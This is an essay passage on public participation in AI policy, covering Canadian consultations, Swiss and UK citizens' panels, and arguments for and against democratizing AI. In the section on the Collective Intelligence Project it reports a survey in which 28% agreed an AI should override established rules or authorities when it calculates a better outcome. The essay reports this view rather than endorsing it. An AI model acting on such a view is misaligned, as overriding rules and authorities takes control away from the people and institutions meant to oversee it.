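The working group first surveyed 1,222 adults from an online panel in November 2020. Together with the research organisation CIFAR and a Université de Montréal laboratory, it then held 19 online workshops between March and May 2021. The workshops attracted 437 people, 149 of them secondary school students. Trained university students led discussions of hypothetical uses of AI and the ethical dilemmas they raised. The working group expected this deliberation to identify disagreements as well as common ground, whereas Goddard had hoped for a "united front".

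People often became less optimistic when they turned from AI in general to its use in familiar settings such as policing, justice and health. This supports Goddard's view that people need to know what AI affects, but it undermines her 2018 suggestion that such knowledge would reassure them.

Anyone could sign up for the workshops, and participants were more likely than the general population to have a university education. The working group acknowledged that it had not reached many of the people AI was most likely to affect and had failed to consult Indigenous peoples.

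Part of the group's mandate was to "foster trust in AI", which is an awkward aim for a public discussion. If a participant learns about a flawed policing system and leaves more suspicious of AI, the workshop has taught them something but failed by this measure. The members seem to have seen this danger, because they wrote that awareness should empower people and not become "a process of manufacturing approval of AI".

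They made eight recommendations, including a free online course, long-term funding for inclusion, and public dialogues in which people would help develop AI policy. ISED's *Meeting summaries* gives some idea of what happened next. In June 2023, the Advisory Council backed three priorities, including "deep citizen engagement on key policies", and the group's co-chairs were to write to the minister. That November, the council approved a consultancy's report on engagement with Indigenous people. The next published summary, from June 2025, covers AI in the public service and Canada's presidency of the G7, but not citizen engagement.

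### Thirty days for a national strategy

The government soon had a chance to follow this advice when it prepared a new national AI strategy. It set up a task force in September 2025 and gave the public 30 days in October to comment. Future of Good reports in *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* that academics and non-profits criticised this "national sprint", and that the task force had a reputation for being "industry-dominated". The task force did include people from a large public-sector union, the First Nations Technology Council and a research centre on media and democracy, but campaigners wanted a separate council for civil society and communities.

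A technology company with a government relations team can write a submission to a 30-day consultation in a week, but a tenants' association whose board meets once a month might hear about the consultation at one meeting and have to approve its answer at the next, with little time to ask the tenants. The short deadline therefore makes it more likely that non-profits will speak for people they haven't consulted, which was already a weakness of Goddard's 2018 conference.

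The proposed AI and Data Act, which never became law, had drawn a similar complaint. In a hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, the Conservative MP Rick Perkins objected that the minister had consulted 300 groups only after introducing the bill. Perkins was in opposition and had reason to find fault. Patrick Rogers of Music Canada, a recording industry association, had also just mentioned an earlier public consultation on AI, when most of his industry said it wasn't ready to discuss the subject. Still, the timing of consultation matters, because by the time a bill reaches Parliament its drafters have already chosen the problem and the type of solution.

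The government launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. On 2 October, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which ISED describes as bringing together "public and private sector stakeholders". Its members will advise on the strategy's goals, including faster adoption of AI, support for "national champions" and Canadian-controlled infrastructure. They will also advise on safety, democracy and sharing AI's benefits. ISED expects their advice to inform later versions of the strategy, so the goals may change. But the government set those goals four months before it launched the council, and ISED's description of the council doesn't mention civil society.

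### Participation without power

Critics of public participation often cite the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she argued that participation is meaningful only if it gives power to people who lack it, and ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens. The table applies her ladder to the earlier example of a city that wants software to rank applicants for social housing.

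| Rung | What the city might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Put tenants on a powerless committee and cite their presence as support |
| 2. Therapy | Hold sessions to cure tenants of their fear of the software |
| 3. Informing | Send out a leaflet on how the ranking works |
| 4. Consultation | Ask for comments and remain free to ignore them |
| 5. Placation | Give a few chosen tenants seats on a board that officials can overrule |
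| 6. Partnership | Negotiate the rules with tenants, so that neither side can change them alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Give tenants a majority on the board that approves or rejects the software |
| 8. Citizen control | Let a tenants' organisation run the allocation of homes |

Arnstein classed the bottom two rungs as non-participation, the next three as tokenism and only the top three as citizen power.

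The UN meeting belongs roughly on the fourth rung, since the experts gave advice that officials and governments could ignore. The fit is loose because Arnstein was writing about citizens affected by a programme, not invited experts. Canada's Advisory Council and its strategy task force belong on the fifth rung. The 2021 workshops involved hours of deliberation, but they are on the fourth rung with the 2025 public consultation because the ladder measures who has power, not how well people discuss the issues. The federal aim of fostering trust and Goddard's early hope of reassuring people are both uncomfortably close to the second rung.

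None of the cases reaches partnership, and weaker participation can do harm. A government that has already decided to speed up the adoption of AI can hold a consultation, publish the number of responses and describe the policy as the public's. Opponents then find it harder to complain that nobody asked them. Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano call such practices participation-washing in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They also point out that participation is work, and that organisations often don't properly recognise or pay for it. A small charity that spends several days on a submission loses that time for its other work, whether or not any official acts on the submission.

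Canada's consultation had some of the warning signs of participation-washing, including the short deadline and the make-up of the task force. Proving it would also require showing that the main decisions were fixed beforehand, for example by comparing the final strategy with a draft written before October 2025.

A higher rung is not always better. The 437 workshop participants were volunteers with more education than average, so giving them control of AI policy would have been unfair to everyone else. An elected government should be free to reject their advice, but it should tell people at the start what they can still change and explain afterwards why it rejected what it did. Together, these steps would make participation-washing much harder without requiring the government to give up any power.

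### When advice does change the agenda

Defenders of advisory work can reply that people without a vote on a decision may still influence which options the decision-makers consider. The best Canadian example comes from artists' organisations. The CDCE, a coalition for cultural diversity, sums up its members' demands on generative AI as "ART", for authorization, remuneration and transparency. AI companies would need permission to use artists' work, and would have to pay for it and disclose what they used. The coalition's director, Marie-Julie Desrochers, put its case to the House of Commons heritage committee in October 2025, in *Appearance on the Impacts of Technological Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the first recommendation of its report to the House, the committee asks the government to protect artists according to the "ART principle", spelled out in the same three words.

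This is much stronger evidence of influence than the UN documents provide for Goddard. "Inclusive and participatory" is a stock phrase that dozens of people might have suggested, but few would independently arrive at the same acronym with the same three demands. Other witnesses may have used it too, so the coalition may not deserve all the credit, but the idea almost certainly came from the cultural sector.

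The example also shows that this kind of influence favours groups with professional staff and a clear financial demand. The coalition has both because its members include organisations that collect royalties for musicians and writers. A food bank's clients have neither, and would find it much harder to get a slogan into a parliamentary report.

The government doesn't have to adopt the ART principle, but the committee requested a formal response to its report, so ministers must answer it publicly, which they don't have to do for a comment submitted to an online consultation.

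## Citizens' panels on AI and the objection that experts should decide

The artists whose three demands reached a parliamentary report had an organisation to speak for them. People without one can come to an event like Goddard's, but only if they hear about it and have the time. In 2018, they also had to be able to afford a ticket. The organisers of a citizens' panel (or assembly) instead seek out ordinary people, usually choosing them by lot and in a way that mirrors the population. The members then deliberate and make recommendations.

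### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the final report from the EPFL AI Center at a Swiss technical university, gives figures for almost every step of a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The country's statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. The organisers wrote to each person with a link to a questionnaire about AI, which also asked whether they would give up four days to discuss it. Of the 7,000, 734 answered and 177 volunteered for the 40 places.

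The organisers could have drawn 40 names at random, but a simple draw often misses small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, each seat has a 95% chance of going to someone outside it. The chance that the group gets no seats on a panel of 11 is 0.95 to the power of 11, or about 57%. On a panel of 40, it is still about 13%. Many organisers therefore set quotas. A 5% quota reserves two of 40 seats, but only about half a seat on a panel of 11, so the organisers have to give the group either more than its share or nothing.

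The Swiss organisers used a weighted draw, which serves much the same purpose. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and gave better odds to volunteers from groups that would otherwise have been underrepresented.

| | Answered (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
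| On the political right (8–10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers had more formal education than the respondents as a whole and were less often on the right. The draw more than reversed the education gap but only partly corrected the political one. The 8.1% here means three people. Weighting also can't correct for traits the organisers didn't measure. For instance, the members turned out to be regular voters, as one would expect of people willing to spend two weekends on public policy.

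A representative panel isn't always the right group to ask. If people waiting for social housing make up 2% of a city, a representative panel of 40 would include about one of them, which seems too few when the subject is the software that ranks their applications. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI* describes citizens' assemblies as one tradition among several, concerned mainly with defensible ways to decide on everyone's behalf. Goddard's method of going through community organisations is better for finding the people a system affects most. Organisers can combine the two approaches by reserving extra panel seats for those people.

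The Swiss members spent their first day agreeing on rules for discussion, hearing an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and talking to two members of parliament. On the second day they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters, which they cut to five issues on the third. On the last day they drafted proposals in groups, debated them together and voted where they had to choose. Facilitators from Demoscan, a Swiss association, ran the discussions and warned members about unequal speaking time. The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

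Whoever picks the speakers has a lot of influence over such results. The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, helped fund it and supplied the main lecturer, and one proposal asks for lasting funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. The members may well have reached this view on their own, since 57% of the survey's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people can't easily judge what a briefing left out, so it would be safer to have a separate group, including critics, choose the speakers.

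In the final step, the authority that commissioned the panel responds officially, explaining which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. No authority commissioned the Swiss assembly. Its organisers describe the proposals as a basis for further discussion and report no official response.

### What three other processes changed

The process behind the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence began in Goddard's city in November 2017. The Université de Montréal held library cafés and workshops for the process there and elsewhere in the province, including Quebec City. Organisers did not choose the participants by lot, and it is unclear how many of the 500 or more were ordinary citizens. Participants worked from a preliminary text that, according to the Montréal Declaration website, set out seven fundamental values. A draft gives newcomers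 something to respond to, but it also influences what they discuss. Someone who thinks welfare offices shouldn't use AI at all has to challenge the draft's starting point before getting to the details.

The Université de Montréal released the results of the deliberations in June 2018, and the finished Declaration sets out ten principles. Marc-Antoine Dilhac later presented it to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, but the presentation doesn't show that lawmakers changed anything because of the Declaration.

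The UK People's Panel on AI chose its members by lottery. It met in London during the AI Fringe, a week of events held alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) announced that the Sortition Foundation would select 12 members at random, and 11 took part. Over four days they attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts and tried out generative AI tools.

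Tim Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists the panel's seven recommendations:

1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens;
2. a British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making";
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at work and at home;
4. training for workers, perhaps with money from employers;
5. a continuing national conversation that keeps the panel itself in being;
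6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs;
7. transparency from everyone involved.

Several of these are so broad that a minister could accept them without doing anything. The best idea is the panel's suggestion, under transparency, of an equivalent to an aircraft's black box, a record that would protect a company's secrets but could be opened by investigators when something went wrong.

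Davies quotes the deputy head of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, who told the panel that it was the most important event of his week. Connected by Data later took the recommendations to a techUK conference, according to its *People's Panel Bulletin* (2024), and panel members spoke at events on AI in education. In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the organisers welcomed a government policy paper that reflected some of the week's themes, such as bias and skills, but many other speakers had also raised them. The panel asked for a permanent role but seems not to have been given one. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a more recent report that still recommended a standing citizens' assembly to the British government.

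The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, works on a much larger scale. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports six Global Dialogues with over 10,000 participants across more than 70 countries. CIP sampled people by population group and used AI to help with facilitation and translation. An even spread would mean roughly 140 participants per country over the year, too few to say much about any one country.

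The participants broadly wanted transparency, explanations and a way to seek redress, as people at Goddard's conference had. But 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. This is awkward for anyone who sees participation as a defence of democracy, because some of the public may want to hand decisions to AI.

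CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used these findings. CIP also runs evaluations of AI models, which it says "influenced model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning", but it doesn't identify a model or a release that changed. Its most promising idea is to turn public views into tests. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives deliberated on political bias in AI, in a process that produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for evaluating models. A developer can test a new model against these, but not against a call for inclusive collaboration. CIP lists OpenAI and Anthropic as partners and Google's charitable arm as a funder. These links give it access to the people who build the models, but also a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

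The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, which launched in Paris in February 2025, had plans on a similar scale. In Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, two of the coalition's organisers said they aimed to engage 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries in 2025 and 2026. The coalition had already helped to hold a student assembly with nearly 70 participants. The plan was plausible because Missions Publiques, one of the coalition's founders, had previously run a project in which more than 5,500 citizens in 77 countries deliberated on the future of the internet. But the article predates the main deliberations on AI, so it doesn't cover their results.

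None of these organisers names a law, a budget or a product that participants changed. Panels on other subjects have had more effect. In Ireland, parliament set up an assembly that recommended changing the law on abortion, and a referendum followed in 2018. The main difference is probably that the Irish parliament had asked for the assembly's recommendations, whereas the organisers of the AI panels had to find someone to consider theirs.

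### Why not leave it to the experts?

Philosophers call rule by the most knowledgeable people "epistocracy". *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reason against letting such people choose the values in AI systems. Experts might serve the public badly, for example by worsening inequality, or it might be wrong to impose values on people even when the results are good. In the earlier example of the benefits office, suppose that specialists and a citizens' panel would both pick the lenient setting. The office then doesn't need a panel if only results matter, but if imposing values is wrong in itself, claimants can still object when the specialists decide alone, because neither they nor their fellow citizens had a say.

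The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh relies heavily on reasons of the second kind. He thinks people can broadly agree that they want security or a fair society, but disagree about what these goods mean in practice and for whom. In his view, policy-makers and companies skip this discussion and go straight from vague principles to detailed laws and technical choices. He calls this gap a democratic deficit. One of his examples is the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act in December 2023, which a small number of representatives conducted without citizens. Under his proposals, experts would keep an important role, but citizens would be able to take part in decisions and contest them.

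Coeckelbergh draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which treats taking part in public life as a duty as well as a right, and concludes that schools should prepare people for it. His argument gives Goddard a better reason for AI literacy than reassurance does. It fits less well with her "united front", because he wants any definition of the common good to remain open to challenge. His European example is weaker than he suggests. Elected members of the European Parliament and national governments took part in those negotiations, so citizens were arguably represented in the usual way.

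In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, addressed to a United Nations meeting in July 2026, Tim Davies and his colleagues make a more practical case. They argue that AI policy will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people it affects help to shape it. They ask the leaders of international bodies to create "docking points", places in the official process where those in power would consider the results of public deliberation. For instance, a UN meeting might set aside a session for governments to respond to recommendations from assemblies in 20 countries. This would address the main weakness of the AI panels so far.

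The UN meeting drew over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the recurring themes, a term that usually refers to organisations rather than citizens selected by lot. Davies considers the evidence for participation "clear", but other advocates are more cautious. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* warns that participation could remain a "side road" unless its advocates can build stronger evidence.

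### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. One of his objections is that new forms of participation overlap with existing institutions. A city that ranks housing applicants with software already has discrimination law, an elected council that can question its officials, and courts that can hear appeals. If these work badly, the city should fix them. A panel adds a body with a weaker mandate than the council's, and residents who dislike the result may not know whom to blame.

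Participation also takes money and time. Suppose a panel costs the city $200,000. The same money might employ two caseworkers for a year to recheck rejected applications, which could help more applicants than a set of recommendations would. The burden on participants is also uneven. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) quotes Himmelreich's point that marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. People who already have influence may therefore gain more, and they can call the result democratic.

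He also calls democratization "morally myopic", and the Swiss assembly suggests one way it could be. Of the six problems in its survey, biased or unfair decisions worried the fewest people (50%, compared with 81% for malicious uses such as hacking). The assembly did not mention discrimination in any of its proposals. Most people may never face a biased system, so a panel that reflects the majority can easily overlook those who do.

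Wielinga and Buijsman answer the charge of duplication by arguing that laws leave many important choices open. If parliament required a watermark on everything generative AI produces, it would still not have decided whether companies may replace their translators with AI. They are right that laws leave gaps, but a union or a regulator might fill them better than a panel.

On cost, *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and proposes spending on participation in proportion to risk. That seems right. A $200,000 panel would be reasonable for software that could wrongly refuse homes to hundreds of families, but not for a library's chatbot.

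The objection about injustice is harder to answer. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and recording their views so that anyone can check what came of them. They accept that some people, such as claimants too ill to work, still won't be able to take part, and that officials will have to learn about their needs in other ways. A lottery also helps, because people don't need the right contacts to be invited. But only about one in 40 people who received the Swiss letter volunteered, so most of the selection happened before the draw, when people decided whether to volunteer.

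Himmelreich also says the call to democratize AI rests on weak grounds. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that people have reason to want a voice whatever the outcome, and cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. For Goddard, this suggests that literacy without control may not achieve much. But it also suggests that an authority might make a decision seem fairer by letting people discuss it while intending to change nothing, which would be participation-washing. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but they too accept that democratization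 may have drawbacks.

Goddard and Himmelreich agree more than his title suggests. He would rather improve the democratic quality of public administration than add participation, and the independent body called for at her conference, which could hear complaints and audit systems, would do roughly that. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression also called for a digital ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, so the idea has support beyond the non-profits and researchers at her event. His point about cost applies to her more directly. Attending her conference took money and working time from small charities, and her later paid fellowships for artists only partly address this.

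### Complexity and speed

In *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, Buhmann and Fieseler support public deliberation on AI but recognise two obstacles: the systems are opaque, and experts know far more about them than citizens do. Citizens who can't check what an expert tells them may adopt the expert's view, in which case the panel adds little except an appearance of consent.

The usual reply is that citizens and experts should divide the work. In *The urban right to AI*, residents decide on objectives, limits and acceptable risks, and experts work within them. The People's Panel likewise said what its black box record should achieve and left the design to engineers. Connected by Data quotes a panel member, Janet, who remembers someone telling the panel that ordinary citizens can't understand the technology. She thought they could still ask, "What's the value? Does society want it?"

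Some technical settings are also choices about values, such as how strict the benefits office's program should be. Experts therefore have to tell the panel which settings these are, and the panel can't easily notice one that they fail to mention. Hearing from experts who disagree with one another is probably the best protection against such omissions.

The objection that experts should decide mostly does not apply to Goddard's case, because she wants citizens and civil society to add to expert advice, not replace it. It would apply if she had proposed letting a panel overrule engineers on whether a system is safe, but she has not.

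Another objection is that AI changes faster than citizens can deliberate. The Swiss assembly met in November 2025 and its organisers published the final report the following February. A recommendation about a particular product might have been out of date by then. However, expert committees and parliaments are slow too, and many recommendations don't depend on the latest model. In 2018, Goddard's conference called for a right to appeal against automated decisions, which is just as relevant now.

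Organisers can also work faster. Connected by Data went from designing the People's Panel to running it in six weeks. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had worried that this was too fast for good deliberation but concluded that it wasn't, though she was judging her own work. The University of Edinburgh report recommends a standing assembly, which would save time because organisers would not have to set up a new panel for each question.

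The Swiss organisers blame their response rate of about 10% partly on short deadlines and partly on the technical subject, which may have put off people who felt they didn't know enough about AI. Goddard's workshops were for such beginners. Holding a few in libraries and community centres before the invitation letters go out might persuade more of them to reply. Organisers could test this by comparing response rates in towns with and without a workshop.
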